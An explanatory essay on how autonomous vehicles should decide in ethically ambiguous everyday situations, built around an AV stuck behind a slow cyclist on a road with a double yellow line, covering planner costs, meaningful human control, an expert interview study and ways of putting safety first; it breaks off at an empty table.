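# Design principles for autonomous vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous situations

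## Everyday driving decisions with no clearly right answer

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is driven by software, whether or not a human must be ready to take over. Most of its decisions on an ordinary trip are uncontroversial, such as stopping at red lights and keeping its distance from the car in front. Others are harder because people on the road have conflicting interests and no manoeuvre serves all of them, as can happen when an AV is behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road. AVs need principles for such decisions, and engineers, philosophers and lawmakers have proposed some.

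*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario written for interviews with AV experts. A passenger is on the way to an important meeting and will arrive just in time if the AV keeps to its current speed, at which the trip takes 20 minutes. The AV then comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. A solid double yellow line forbids crossing the centre of the road from either direction, and no safe passing zone is in view, but the opposite lane is empty for now. The passenger is not late yet but soon will be, because every two minutes spent behind the cyclist adds one minute to the trip. If the AV followed the cyclist the whole way, the trip would take 40 minutes.

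The AV has three options: follow the cyclist, cross the line to overtake, or squeeze past inside the lane.

Following the cyclist is legal and exposes nobody to oncoming traffic, but it delays the passenger and any drivers who queue up behind. Having a car close behind for minutes is also unpleasant for the cyclist, even though nobody is trying to pass. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) cites field studies that link long, close following with stress and a sense of danger. The AV can ease this by staying further back, which adds almost no delay for the passenger once the car has slowed to cycling speed.

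Crossing the line gives the passenger the minutes back. If the AV swings out far enough, it also gives the cyclist a wide gap and then a clear road behind. The losers are harder to point to. They include whoever might come round the next bend in the opposite lane, and the road authority, which put the line there for safety and has an interest in drivers taking its markings seriously. (Whether the law makes an exception for slow cyclists varies from country to country.)

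Squeezing past the cyclist keeps the AV on the lawful side of the lane marking, but it is probably the most dangerous option for the cyclist. In a lane 3 metres wide, a car that measures 2 metres across the mirrors leaves 1 metre for both the cyclist and the gap between them, and the cyclist can use that up with one swerve round a pothole.

### How the software chooses

AV software commonly works in four stages. Perception uses cameras, radar and laser sensors to identify what is around the vehicle, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead, two solid lines and an empty lane. Prediction estimates where everything will be over the next few seconds. The planner compares possible paths and speeds and picks one, and control turns that choice into steering, acceleration and braking. Most of the ethical choices are made in the planner, but prediction affects them too. If the prediction stage underestimates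 the chance that the cyclist will swerve, the planner will rate squeezing past as safer than it is.

A planner can take account of a consideration in two ways. A hard constraint is a condition that every path must meet, whatever else it offers. A cost is a penalty that the planner adds up and trades against other penalties. The design that Suryana and colleagues tested in simulation has both. Its path planner strings together short, precomputed movements and searches for the combination with the lowest total of

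J = w₁·length + w₂·smoothness + w₃·obstacle clearance + w₄·traffic rule,

where each term is a penalty (for a long path, a jerky one, one that runs close to obstacles, one that enters a forbidden area) and each w is a weight that the engineers choose. A controller then works out, at every time step, the acceleration and steering that keep the car near the chosen path. The limits on acceleration and steering are hard constraints there. No saving elsewhere buys a sharper turn than the limit allows.

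The ban on the opposite lane, by contrast, is a penalty. Its weight w₄ is normally so large that the search avoids the lane almost as if it were blocked. Lowering the weight makes paths through the lane available again. None of the four terms penalizes time lost behind a cyclist, so another part of the system has to prompt this kind of planner to overtake.

A toy planner with only two penalties shows how a weighted penalty differs from a hard constraint. Suppose each second of delay adds 1 point and each crossing of the line adds 50. The planner will cross as soon as it expects to lose more than 50 seconds. An engineer who thinks this is too permissive might raise the crossing penalty to 500 points. But if a cyclist stays ahead for the whole trip and delays the passenger by 20 minutes, the delay adds 1,200 points, so the planner still crosses. Only a hard constraint rules the crossing out,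 but then if a fallen tree blocks the lane, the car has no permitted path and stands there until somebody removes the tree. Whether to write a rule as a constraint or a penalty, and how much weight to give the penalty, is therefore a moral choice as much as a technical one, even if nobody on the engineering team describes it that way.

How much the planner's decision matters depends on whether a person can take over. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2 the software steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road the whole time. At level 3 the software drives alone under certain conditions, and the human may look away but must take over on request. At level 4 the software drives alone within its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions it is designed for) and must bring the car to a safe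 stop if something fails, so nobody on board needs to be able to drive.

When a level 2 car stays behind the cyclist, the driver can still take the wheel, check the road ahead and cross the line, and is responsible for that choice as any driver would be. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2026), in *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios*, the journal version of the interview study, report that several experts expected drivers to do this. A level 3 car can follow a cyclist without help, so it has no reason to ask the human to take over, and the human can step in only on their own initiative. At level 4, the passenger may be reading in the back seat or may be a child. Unless someone has arranged an exception in advance, the car will keep to a rule that a human driver would have bent on the spot.

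### What makes a situation ethically ambiguous

A driving situation is ethically ambiguous when legitimate interests conflict and no available action is clearly best. A passenger's wish to frighten cyclists off the road does not make a situation ambiguous, because that interest is not legitimate.

Suryana and colleagues contrast such situations with ethically straightforward ones, such as when another car cuts in or the car ahead brakes hard. For these, guidelines from UNECE, the United Nations commission that hosts international work on vehicle regulation, compare the AV with a model of a "competent and careful" human driver. The manoeuvre may be technically difficult, but everyone involved benefits from avoiding a crash.

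Factual uncertainty is a different problem. Suppose the AV drives at 40 km/h and the cyclist at 20 km/h, and the AV must gain 30 metres on the cyclist between pulling out and pulling back in. This takes about 5.4 seconds, during which the AV and an oncoming car at the same speed each cover 60 metres. The oncoming lane must therefore be clear for at least 120 metres. If the road bends after 80 metres, the AV's sensors cannot confirm that it is, though a radio message from a car beyond the bend could. Such a message could not settle whether a meeting is a good enough reason to break the rule. In practice the two problems occur together, because someone must decide how certain the AV has to be that the lane is clear, and that depends partly on how much risk one person may impose on another.

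Ethical ambiguity also differs from vagueness in the law. A statute that requires drivers to leave a "safe" gap is vague because it leaves the distance open until a court or regulator sets it. The double yellow line in the scenario clearly forbids crossing, but people who agree on what the rule means can still disagree about whether to make an exception here.

The dilemma best known to the public is the unavoidable crash. As an AV approaches a tunnel, a person suddenly appears in its path, and the car can only run the person over or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Philosophers call this a trolley case, after a family of thought experiments about a runaway trolley. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, gives three conditions for one: a collision is imminent and unavoidable, the agent can choose how to distribute the resulting harm, and the agent knows for certain what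 each choice will bring. The cyclist scenario meets none of them, because no collision is imminent, the AV can keep following the cyclist indefinitely, and most of what is at stake is uncertain.

### The case for studying ordinary traffic

Himmelreich, a philosopher, argues that the ethics of AVs should pay more attention to what he calls mundane situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with limited visibility or turning left across oncoming traffic. At the crosswalk, a car that brakes early and hard protects any pedestrian who might be there but slows everyone behind it. In the left turn, a car that accepts short gaps forces oncoming drivers to brake, while one that waits for a very long gap holds up the queue. Slowing down when unsure therefore doesn't settle the ethical question in either case, even though both manoeuvres can look like matters of skill.

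His reply begins with what he calls the challenge of specificity. A human driver understands "slow down" without further instruction, but a programmer has to specify how much, from what distance and under which conditions. Those details depend on whether a driver is close behind and not expecting the car to brake, and on how likely pedestrians are in that neighbourhood at that hour. Human drivers judge this by feel, which is hard to translate into an algorithm.

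Himmelreich doubts that letting the software learn from recorded human driving would avoid the problem. He cites studies in which drivers' readiness to yield varied by region and with the age, race or income of the people concerned, so a system that copies human drivers may also copy their discrimination. Pedestrians are also likely to treat AVs differently from human drivers. If they learn that the car always stops, some will step out in front of it, and recordings of human traffic offer no guide to that behavior.

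His other point, the challenge of scale, is more important to the argument. How one person handles a crosswalk makes little difference overall, but an AV's way of handling it becomes "a general policy", because every vehicle with the same program will do the same at every crosswalk. As an invented example, suppose that overtaking across a solid line ends in a serious crash once in a million attempts. A driver who does it a hundred times a year could expect one crash in ten thousand years and may reasonably never think about it. A fleet of 100,000 AVs with the same habit would make ten million attempts a year and cause about ten serious crashes. The minutes lost by following instead of overtaking multiply in the same way. A matter of personal style for one driver therefore becomes closer to legislation when programmed into a fleet, and its total effects can be estimated in advance.

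Himmelreich argues that values drivers balance without thinking, such as safety, traffic flow, noise and emissions, now need to be balanced explicitly. He asks whether a passenger who is late for a meeting should be able to pay for a more assertive setting, which bears directly on the cyclist scenario. He also describes an unwelcome incentive that trolley cases would not reveal. US tort law bases damages partly on the victim's lost income, so a manufacturer that wanted to hold its liability constant would have reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones.

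Himmelreich's argument is conceptual. He writes that the injuries and deaths resulting from the choice of driving style in mundane situations are "likely to be sizeable", but he does not measure them. He also writes as if all AVs will drive in the same style, although manufacturers differ and revise their software. The point about scale still holds within any single fleet that runs a single software version.

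### What trolley cases are still good for

Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that public and academic discussion has focused mostly on how to program AVs for accidents and whether trolley cases can help. Himmelreich wrote for general readers that "Extreme situations are a distraction," but his academic paper is more careful and grants trolley cases several uses. Philosophers can compare two cases that differ in only one respect to isolate moral distinctions, such as the one between doing harm and allowing it. Psychologists can vary the cases to collect large numbers of intuitions, and teachers can use them to start a discussion. Trolley cases have also revealed that many people approve of AVs that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good but would not want to ride in one, which is a real problem for policy. In a milder,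 everyday version of this problem, people may approve of AVs that wait patiently behind cyclists but still prefer to buy one that does not.

He raises four worries about these uses. The first, which he says depends on engineering facts he cannot settle, is that a real car may never face a crash that is unavoidable but still leaves it a choice. If the steering and brakes have failed, the car cannot choose what to hit. If the car works and is slow enough to leave time for a choice, hitting the wall may only injure the passenger, while the pedestrian may die, so the harms are no longer equal. At a speed that would surely kill the passenger, the car has little control. The second worry is that trolley cases suit software built on explicit principles better than software that learns from examples. The third is that they elicit an individual's moral verdict, whereas a society with deep disagreements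 needs a political settlement. The fourth is that a verdict about outcomes known for certain may not carry over to decisions under risk, and intuitions about such artificial cases may be poor evidence.

The rarity of trolley cases is a popular but weak objection to using them. Himmelreich himself rejects it because rare situations will occur over enough miles, and the software will do something in them whether or not anyone has thought about it. Freewheeling's blog post *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* uses an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. At a hypothetical rate of just one trolley case per 12 billion miles, there would be about 1,000 a year.

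The same post also defends trolley cases by defining them more loosely, as ethically relevant choices between several actions that all foreseeably lead to harm. Such choices are common, but this definition doesn't require an unavoidable collision or certain outcomes. It comes close to covering the AV behind the cyclist, where every option has a downside for someone. On that reading, the two camps disagree more about which method suits these situations than about which situations matter. Developers need some answer for the unavoidable crash, but that answer may not help with the cyclist, where the open questions concern small risks, modest delays and how binding a traffic rule is.

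### Five proposed principles

The proposals for situations of this kind come down to five principles.

- An AV should respond to human reasons, meaning the values, intentions and expectations of people that count for or against a manoeuvre.
- Safety comes before speed and comfort, above all the safety of vulnerable road users, the people in traffic without a protective vehicle body, such as pedestrians and cyclists.
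- Traffic rules are default rules, which the AV follows unless a sufficient justification for departing from them is present.
- A departure, in the sense of breaking a traffic rule on purpose, needs a justification that goes beyond the convenience of the AV's own occupants, and must leave safety intact.
- The right manoeuvre may change with the context, including the road, the traffic, local expectations and the level of automation.

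## Whose reasons the vehicle should follow

The principle that an AV should respond to human reasons does not specify which humans or which of their reasons. When the AV is behind the slow cyclist, the passenger wants to arrive on time, the cyclist wants room, and the road authority wants drivers to stay on their own side of the line. Someone must decide how much each of these reasons counts before the principle can be used to choose a manoeuvre.

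This idea is also called human alignment. An AV is aligned when its behaviour fits what people want or value. This can mean at least four things, and they don't all lead to the same manoeuvre.

The AV might obey its occupant, much as a taxi driver does. A passenger who is running late would then have it cross the line. This has some appeal because the occupant has bought or hired the car, but people outside the car bear part of the risk and never agreed to it.

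The vehicle might instead imitate human drivers. If most drivers on that road cross the line when the opposite lane looks empty, an AV trained on recordings of them will cross it too, and other road users will find it easy to predict. It will also learn their bad habits, including the discriminatory yielding that Himmelreich describes.

A third possibility is for the manufacturer to ask a large sample of the public what the car should do and program the most popular answer. This gives cyclists and pedestrians a say, but a majority that mostly drives may outvote them, and respondents may misjudge how dangerous overtaking is.

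Finally, the AV might respond to justified reasons, the considerations that actually count for or against a manoeuvre, regardless of who holds them. This reading is the most attractive but the hardest to program, because someone has to work out which reasons are good. The theory of meaningful human control is an attempt to explain what responding to reasons involves.

### The tracking condition

The theory comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should keep "meaningful" control without agreeing on what that required. Some critics wanted a human operator to approve every attack shortly before it happened. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that a person can control a machine from a distance in time and space, provided the machine responds to the right reasons.

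They adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On that theory, people control what they do only if the process behind their decisions can recognize strong reasons to act differently and respond to them. An agoraphobic lacks this kind of control if they see that somebody in the street needs help but their phobia stops them from going out.

The tracking condition applies the same test to a machine together with the people and institutions around it. This system must be demonstrably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between a person and the outcome. Correct behaviour does not satisfy the condition unless the behaviour would have changed accordingly had the relevant facts or reasons been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that distinguished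 wolves from huskies without a mistake, but only by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

An AV could fail in the same way. Suppose a car always stays 15 metres behind cyclists, but only because its software treats every slow object as an obstacle. It would also stay 15 metres behind a tractor, and it would not drop back further if the cyclist began to wobble. An engineer could check for this in simulation by changing one fact at a time, such as whether the cyclist wobbles, a van appears in the opposite lane, ten cars queue up behind, or the passenger has a heart attack. The car's behaviour should change when the new fact matters morally and stay the same when it doesn't. No real system will pass every such test, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that designers may need to set a threshold for sufficient reliability.

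The definition requires the system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. They may belong to designers, programmers or legislators as well as to the person in the car. An AV that ignores its passenger's wish to overtake can therefore still be under meaningful human control if it responds to the legislator's reasons for the line. A system can even meet the condition while serving bad ends, as in the example of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war.

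Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that an AV must be able to comply with all traffic rules at all times. They add that it must sometimes also follow unwritten conventions that reflect road users' interests, though possibly not individual drivers' private interpretations of them. The first requirement makes the tracking condition an awkward basis for justifying crossing a double yellow line. Crossing would not contradict the requirement, since a car that can always comply need not always do so, but the justification has to come from elsewhere.

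### Near and distant reasons

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges reasons on a scale from near to distant so that designers can use the condition. It starts from a traffic psychology model that divides driving into strategic planning (where to go), tactical manoeuvring (whether to overtake) and operational control (steering and braking). It then adds the norms and values of a society, which are more distant than the driver's own plans.

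A near reason, such as an intention to steer left, is simple and close in time to the behaviour it explains. A distant reason, such as a plan to go home, is more complex and affects behaviour through nearer ones. The plan explains a left turn only because the driver also intends to take a certain road. How near a reason is depends on its order among the reasons, not on the delay in seconds. Somebody on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater waits about 14 minutes for the response, but the intention to steer is still the nearest reason for that response.

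Different people typically hold reasons at different points on the scale. In the cyclist scenario, a passenger's wish to pull out now is near, and the plan to reach the meeting on time is more distant. The road authority's concern for safety, expressed by painting the line, is more distant still.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to analyse a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla Model S was driving with its level 2 "autopilot" on and its sensors failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. If only near reasons mattered, the driver had control, because the car would have stopped had he braked in time. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car failed to respond to that more distant reason, both because it did not detect the lorry and because it was not built to slow down and stop in the emergency lane when the driver ignored its warnings.

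The crash is also a reason not to simply obey the occupant, even when there is only one. The driver wanted both to hand over the driving and to stay alive, and the car acted on the first wish when the two conflicted. A late passenger who says "overtake" presumably also wants to reach the meeting unhurt.

However, the scale does not rank reasons by importance. The authority's purpose is more distant than the passenger's plan, but that doesn't mean it should prevail. Few people would say it should if the passenger were having a heart attack. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that designers still have to make moral choices and that people will disagree about them.

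### Reasons that justify and reasons that only motivate

Most philosophers who write about action distinguish normative reasons from motivating ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. A normative reason counts in favour of an action, while a motivating reason is the consideration someone actually acts on. Suppose a driver pulls out because he believes the opposite lane is clear, while a motorcycle is coming round the bend. His belief explains why he pulls out, but the motorcycle means he should have stayed where he was.

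The tracking condition could refer to either kind of reason. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) observes that others in the debate take it to mean something close to motivating reasons, and argues that control requires a system to track normative ones. An AV that tracks motivating reasons carries out the intentions of whoever is in charge, including mistaken or selfish ones, whereas one that tracks normative reasons would not pull out in front of the motorcycle, whatever its passenger believed. On the normative reading, the commander's unlawful attack would presumably no longer satisfy the tracking condition.

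This correction may put the theory in conflict with many versions of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. Veluwenkamp argues that if tracking is to help determine who is responsible, as its supporters say it does, then normative reasons must be agent-relative, meaning that a consideration can be a reason for one person without being a reason for everyone. Parents, for example, have special reasons to help their own children. Many versions of consequentialism treat reasons as the same for everybody, so an engineer who wants the planner to minimize the sum of harm and delay across all road users may be unable to claim the theory's support.

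Justifying reasons are also harder to identify in practice. Researchers can find out what motivates people by asking or watching them, but they have to argue that a reason justifies something, and the argument may be inconclusive. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) treats cases in which reasons don't settle what to do as a problem for the tracking condition. The cyclist scenario may be such a case. If the reasons for following and for overtaking are evenly matched, or can't be compared on a common scale, the car seems equally responsive whichever it does, and its designers need some other way to choose.

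### Interviews with eighteen experts

Suryana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, interviewed experts to find out which reasons an AV should track. They contacted 35 through their own networks and referrals, and 18 took part. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel. Their fields ranged from motion planning and safety validation to psychology, and three listed ethics among their specialties.

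The interviews took 45 to 60 minutes and began with open questions, such as what automated vehicles (AVs) should consider when planning a manoeuvre and which moral aspects should matter. The researchers split the answers into single statements and separated the behaviour an expert recommended from the reason for it. They sorted the reasons into four levels: normative (values, laws and social expectations), strategic (goals for the trip), tactical (manoeuvres) and operational (moment-to-moment control). The table lists the thirteen categories that emerged, with the levels at which experts described the behaviour they wanted.

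| Category | What experts wanted the AV to do | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Leave extra room where the view is blocked, limit speed near pedestrians | All four |
| Rule compliance | Obey signals and signs like a predictable "good driver" | Normative, tactical, operational |
| Fairness | Protect people equally whatever their wealth, and shield those who are most easily hurt | Normative, strategic, tactical |
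| Interaction management | Work out what others intend and signal its own manoeuvres | Normative, strategic, tactical |
| Cultural adaptation | Adjust to local customs without copying unsafe habits | Normative, strategic, tactical |
| Social appropriateness | Drive courteously and without threatening anyone | Normative, tactical |
| Environmental impact | Cut emissions by keeping traffic moving smoothly | Normative, strategic |
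| Efficiency | Make good progress and avoid needless hesitation | Strategic, tactical |
| Comfort | Avoid harsh braking and needless yielding | Strategic, tactical |
| Acceptance | Drive in a way that passengers find comfortable and can trust | Strategic, tactical |
| Continuous control | Monitor the surroundings at all times | Operational |
| Control transition | Warn the driver in good time before handing over | Operational |
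| Vigilance and readiness | Avoid relying on a driver to stay alert | Operational |

No new category appeared after the 14th interview, which suggests that more interviews with similar people would have added little. However, five of the categories (environmental impact, acceptance, continuous control, control transition, and vigilance and readiness) each rest on a single expert's statements.

The sorting of reasons into levels is less reliable than the list itself. The researchers measured agreement between their independent codings with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. One pair of coders reached 0.77 for moral reasons and another reached 0.62 for tactical ones. Agreement was only 0.11 to 0.22 for strategic reasons and 0.00 to 0.18 for operational ones. The coders settled their differences by discussion, but another team might well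 sort the reasons differently.

#### What the car will do and what it should do

The experts then watched a video of the cyclist scenario and predicted what the AV and the people involved would do. Some experts also said, without being asked, what the AV should do, and Suryana and colleagues analysed these "should" answers separately from the "will" answers.

Experts who predicted that the AV *will* follow the cyclist mostly said that its programming would forbid crossing the line, or that staying behind was safer. Those who predicted that it *will* overtake mentioned efficiency, comfort and the law. Five of them expected a human driver to take over and cross the line. Another said the AV would overtake because UK law allows drivers to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph.

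Only one expert said that the AV *should* stay behind the cyclist. This expert, the only participant with a background in the legal aspects of AVs, held that cars should still be programmed to follow traffic rules. At least six others said that the AV *should* overtake, even across a double yellow line. They argued that a car crawling behind a bicycle disrupts traffic, which can create risks, and that it raises emissions, frustrates passengers and stresses the cyclist. Some attached conditions, such as keeping an adequate distance from the cyclist.

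One expert took safety as a reason to avoid a risky manoeuvre, and another took it as a reason to keep traffic flowing. A planner instructed to "track safety" therefore could not choose between these options unless the instruction also stated which risks to count and how large they are.

#### How the experts ranked the people involved

In the last task related to the cyclist scenario, seventeen experts ranked the intentions of three parties. The passenger wanted to reach the office on time, the cyclist wanted a safe buffer, and the road policymaker had drawn the double line for public safety.

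| Party | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Road policymaker | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The 18th expert declined to give a ranking, arguing that legal and safety obligations should determine the behaviour, not a trade-off between preferences. Those who put the cyclist first pointed to the cyclist's vulnerability and the duty to minimize harm. Those who put the policymaker first cited the rule of law and the policymaker's role as a representative of the public. The passenger came second or last because a person inside a car is well protected and punctuality carries less moral weight than safety.

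Suryana and colleagues conclude that the safety of vulnerable road users comes first, the wider safety of the road system second and individual convenience last, and they base three guidelines for AV behaviour on this order. Support for the top place is strong, but support for the order of the other two is weaker than the summary suggests. Because no expert put the passenger first or the cyclist last, we can work out the individual rankings from the totals. Seven experts ranked cyclist, passenger, policymaker; five ranked cyclist, policymaker, passenger; and five ranked policymaker, cyclist, passenger. Only 10 of the 17 therefore placed the policymaker above the passenger.

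That second comparison decides the scenario, because putting the cyclist first only rules out squeezing past. The AV can still leave a safe buffer by staying well back or by passing with a wide gap, and choosing between these means weighing the passenger's time against the policymaker's line. The rankings slightly favour staying behind, while the volunteered "should" answers clearly favour overtaking. These results are compatible if the experts also considered benefits to following traffic and to the cyclist, which the ranking task had no place for.

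### From what experts say to what an AV ought to do

The interviews show what a group of specialists believes, but several features of the study make it hard to derive a rule for AVs from those beliefs.

The experts' answers mix predictions with judgements. A statement that an AV will stay behind because its software forbids crossing describes current technology and gives no reason to build cars that way. The experts also had different traffic laws in mind, and only some assumed a driver who could take over. Two experts who disagreed about the manoeuvre may therefore have agreed about the values and differed only about the facts.

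Veluwenkamp's distinction also raises a problem for Suryana and colleagues. They state that by "reasons" they mean normative ones, but they define their strategic, tactical and operational levels in terms of motivations or intentions, and their ranking task asks about intentions as a stand-in for reasons. A passenger's intention to be punctual is a fact about the passenger and does not settle how much punctuality justifies. The ranking cannot distinguish an expert's view of the person from a view of what the person wanted.

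The task also gave the passenger the weakest interest. Twelve experts ranked a cyclist's safety above the passenger's arrival time. The ranking might have been different if the passenger had been on the way to hospital, or if the cyclist had only wanted to ride two abreast with a friend. The list did not include drivers in the opposite lane, who would bear much of the risk of an overtake.

The sample is another limitation. Suryana and colleagues say their findings reflect mainly Western norms, and they suggest that later work include regulators, insurers and urban planners. They also note that nobody has tested whether the order of priorities holds outside this one scenario. More experts would help with some of these problems, but technical expertise, such as knowing how to validate a braking system, does not make someone an authority on how to share risk between strangers.

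The most secure result is probably that the cyclist's safety should come before the passenger's punctuality, and it depends least on the interviews. The cyclist could be killed or seriously injured, while the passenger could lose only a few minutes and is the one who gains from the overtake. This would be a good argument even if the experts had voted the other way, though their near-unanimity does suggest that people from quite different disciplines find it convincing. The interviews mainly supply a list of considerations that designers should not overlook when deciding whether the AV may cross the line.

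### Asking the public

If experts have no special authority, one might ask everybody. The best-known attempt is the Moral Machine, an online experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that asked visitors to choose who should be spared in unavoidable crashes. Awad and colleagues, who published the results in 2018, found that preferences varied considerably between cultures.

The experiment's questions are trolley cases, which have weaknesses as a guide to everyday driving. The answers also vary across cultures, which makes it hard to find one set of preferences for cars sold worldwide. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, suggest that the experiment may have measured how popular different kinds of people are. A widespread preference for saving one sort of person over another may still be a prejudice that no car should act on.

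Public preferences can also conflict with the Delft experts' views. Suryana and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Liu and Liu in which participants favoured AVs programmed to protect their occupants at all costs, whereas none of the 17 experts put the passenger first. The study was about crashes and the experts' answers were about being late, but a manufacturer that followed customer surveys could easily build cars that give too little weight to people outside them.

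Surveys can still provide direct evidence of harms that the planner ought to count. Cyclists, for example, know better than engineers how it feels to have a car behind them for five minutes. Surveys can also show whether people would accept a policy already justified on other grounds. They are less useful for deciding how much risk one group may impose on another, because the size of a majority does little to answer the minority's complaint.

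### The case against ethical reasoning in the vehicle

All of this assumes that an AV's ordinary driving has an ethical side that designers must address. Evans and colleagues argue against what they call the standard view of machine ethics, that machines should simulate human moral reasoning. They argue that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them. It learns nothing about real cats from the label "cat" on an image, and a concept like dignity is far harder to capture. Human moral deliberation draws on history, education and a grasp of the whole context, none of which is in the data. They also warn that people who see machines as moral agents will start to hold the machines responsible.

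*Automated Driving Without Ethics* concludes that the ethics belongs to the designers and the machine only has to behave accordingly, which is less radical than the chapter's title suggests. Evans and colleagues imagine a coffee machine that decides for itself whom to serve, and always serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, but its behaviour is discriminatory to the people in front of it. Designers must therefore build limits into any machine that acts on its own among people, so that it does no harm or as little as possible.

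Stated this way, the position is compatible with the tracking condition, which requires a car's behaviour to vary with human reasons, much as the mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature of a room. The condition does not require the car to understand those reasons.

The disagreement is about everyday traffic. Evans and colleagues hold that in regular driving an AV can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, for instance by slowing down or keeping more distance near cyclists, so general design principles such as transparency and privacy are enough. In their view, rules for settling competing claims are needed only in abnormal conditions, such as an inevitable collision or a risky manoeuvre that puts the passenger's safety in conflict with someone else's.

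This is plausible for an open highway, but less so behind the cyclist. The AV can keep everybody safe by staying well back, but the passenger is still delayed, traffic still queues, and the cyclist is still uneasy. None of these concerns is a claim to safety in the narrow sense. If the AV overtakes, whether it satisfies everyone's claim to safety depends on how small a risk has to be before it no longer counts, which is an ethical question.

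The planner that Evans and colleagues propose points the same way. It scores each possible action partly by

consequences = traffic-rule cost + Σᵢ wᵢ · proximityᵢ,

where proximityᵢ is a penalty for moving closer to road user i. The weight wᵢ reflects the strength of that person's claim relative to the passengers'. A larger weight makes the car slow down or keep further away. They apply these weights in all driving situations, including normal ones, so their software compares the claims of cyclists and passengers on every trip. They want the weights to reflect what the public finds acceptable and mention age group, gender and type of road user as possible criteria, while insisting that the weights must not express bias. With gender on the list, it is hard to see how designers would keep the two apart.

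A critic could go further and treat the AV as an ordinary product that should meet safety standards and obey traffic law, without engineers trying to weigh anyone's reasons. The expert who declined to rank the three parties and the one who wanted the car to stay behind both come close to this view. Its advantages are that inspectors can test compliance and no company has to decide whose time matters. But the car would then follow the cyclist for as long as the line continued, delaying the passenger and everybody in the queue. Somebody would have to defend that policy to them, and under this proposal it would be legislators and standards bodies, who arguably have a better claim to the task than a manufacturer does.

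## What it means to put safety first

The Delft experts ranked the cyclist's safety above the passenger's punctuality. Few people would object to a car that puts safety first, but a programmer writing this principle into a planner can interpret it in three ways.

Putting safety first can mean lexical priority, where no gain in any other value can make up for any loss of safety. It can mean giving risk a very heavy weight, so that only a large gain in time or comfort outweighs it. Or it can mean setting a threshold, so that other values count only when risk is below an acceptable level. In all three, risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity.

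### Why strict priority fails

Under lexical priority, the planner looks for the path with the lowest risk and considers time or comfort only to break a tie. Because every trip is riskier than staying parked, the car never leaves. In a preprint of the interview study, *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one of the Delft experts says that safety is essential but that giving priority to zero risk could result in no movement at all. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise warn that an AV that accepts no residual risk runs into what roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

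Strict priority for safety would keep the car parked unless the ordering applies only once somebody has asked for a trip. Even then, time and comfort would almost never affect the car's decisions on the road, because two paths rarely have exactly the same estimated risk. If following a cyclist has a risk of 0.0000010 and overtaking has a risk of 0.0000011, the car follows, whether this delays the passenger by one minute or ten. Engineers can fix this by treating risks within a small margin as equal, but then somebody has to choose the margin, and the rule becomes a kind of threshold.

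### What a heavy weight has to specify

Giving safety a heavy weight still lets the car move, because a large enough gain in time can outweigh a small enough risk. But the weight may protect people less than its size suggests. Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) discusses an example from a patent awarded to Google, in which an AV has stopped at an intersection behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give it a better view, at a small risk of a crash. The patent's table gives being hit by an oncoming vehicle a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 per cent, which multiply to 2. Interference with a planned right turn has a magnitude of only 50, but it is certain to happen, so it counts for the full 50. The crash therefore has one twenty-fifth as much influence on the decision as the interference with the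 turn, even though it is rated 400 times as bad.

Weighing by probability is supposed to work this way, and the patent's figures are only an illustration. But they show that a large number in a table does not by itself put safety first. Designers have to state how much weight risk gets relative to everything else, and then check what that weighting implies.

Suppose that overtaking the cyclist has a one in ten million chance of killing somebody and saves the passenger ten minutes. A planner that simply adds up risk and delay will overtake unless it counts a death as at least as bad as about 190 years of delay. If four more cars are queuing behind, each with one person who would also save ten minutes, the figure rises to about 950 years. The designers therefore also have to decide whether many people's small delays can together outweigh one person's life. Many people would say they can't,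 but Geisslinger and colleagues observe that authorities already weigh acceptable risk against traffic flow when they set urban speed limits.

### What a threshold has to specify

A risk threshold is easier to explain to the public than an exchange rate between safety and other goals. A UN framework document that Geisslinger and colleagues quote requires that an AV "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk", which sets a threshold without giving a number for it.

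Regulators still have to set the number, and they also have to choose how to measure risk when the outcome is uncertain. For example, a hypothetical manoeuvre might have a 1 in 2,000 chance of a collision of severity 100 and otherwise do no harm. Four common measures of its risk give very different results.

| Measure | What it states | Result |
|---|---|---|
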